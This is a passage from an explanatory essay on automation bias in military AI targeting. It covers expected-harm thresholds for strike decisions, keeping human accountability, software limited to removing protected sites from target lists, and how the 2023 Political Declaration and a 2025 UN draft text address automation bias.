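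Part of this objection concerns the cutoff, which treats every error as equally harmful. If attacking wrongly is *k* times as harmful as wrongly holding fire, attacking does less expected harm only when the probability that the target is valid exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 99, that probability must exceed 99%. Even this higher cutoff would work only if the software's probabilities stayed accurate when an enemy was trying to deceive it, and fact-checking provides no evidence on whether they would.

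The rest of the objection would apply even to software that was always right, because many people think a human should decide whether to kill someone and be answerable for it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may want people to make the final decisions in some fields. Under that constraint, the best policy they found was to show people the AI's estimate every time.

The objection is weaker when the software can only prevent an attack. A military could let it remove confidently identified hospitals from a target list and leave every decision to strike with a person. Some removals would mistakenly protect an enemy position, so people would still need to check a sample. Operators might also come to assume that anything left on the list was safe to attack, just as some Central Command staff reportedly assumed that Maven would flag old intelligence.

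### What official texts ask for

Governments have begun to name automation bias in documents on military AI, two of which Kahn and colleagues quote. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits. A provisional text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, dated May 2025, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

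The Declaration's passage relies on training. The UN wording is broader and would cover any of the changes described here, from shuffling a list to recording a first choice. States are also asked to detect the bias, which would require exercises that include wrong advice or a later check of which recommendations were right.

Neither passage mentions the opposite error, rejecting good advice. A state could follow both passages by making its operators more suspicious of everything the software recommends, which some of these experiments suggest would make their decisions worse. Testing operators with both right and wrong advice would show whether that had happened.
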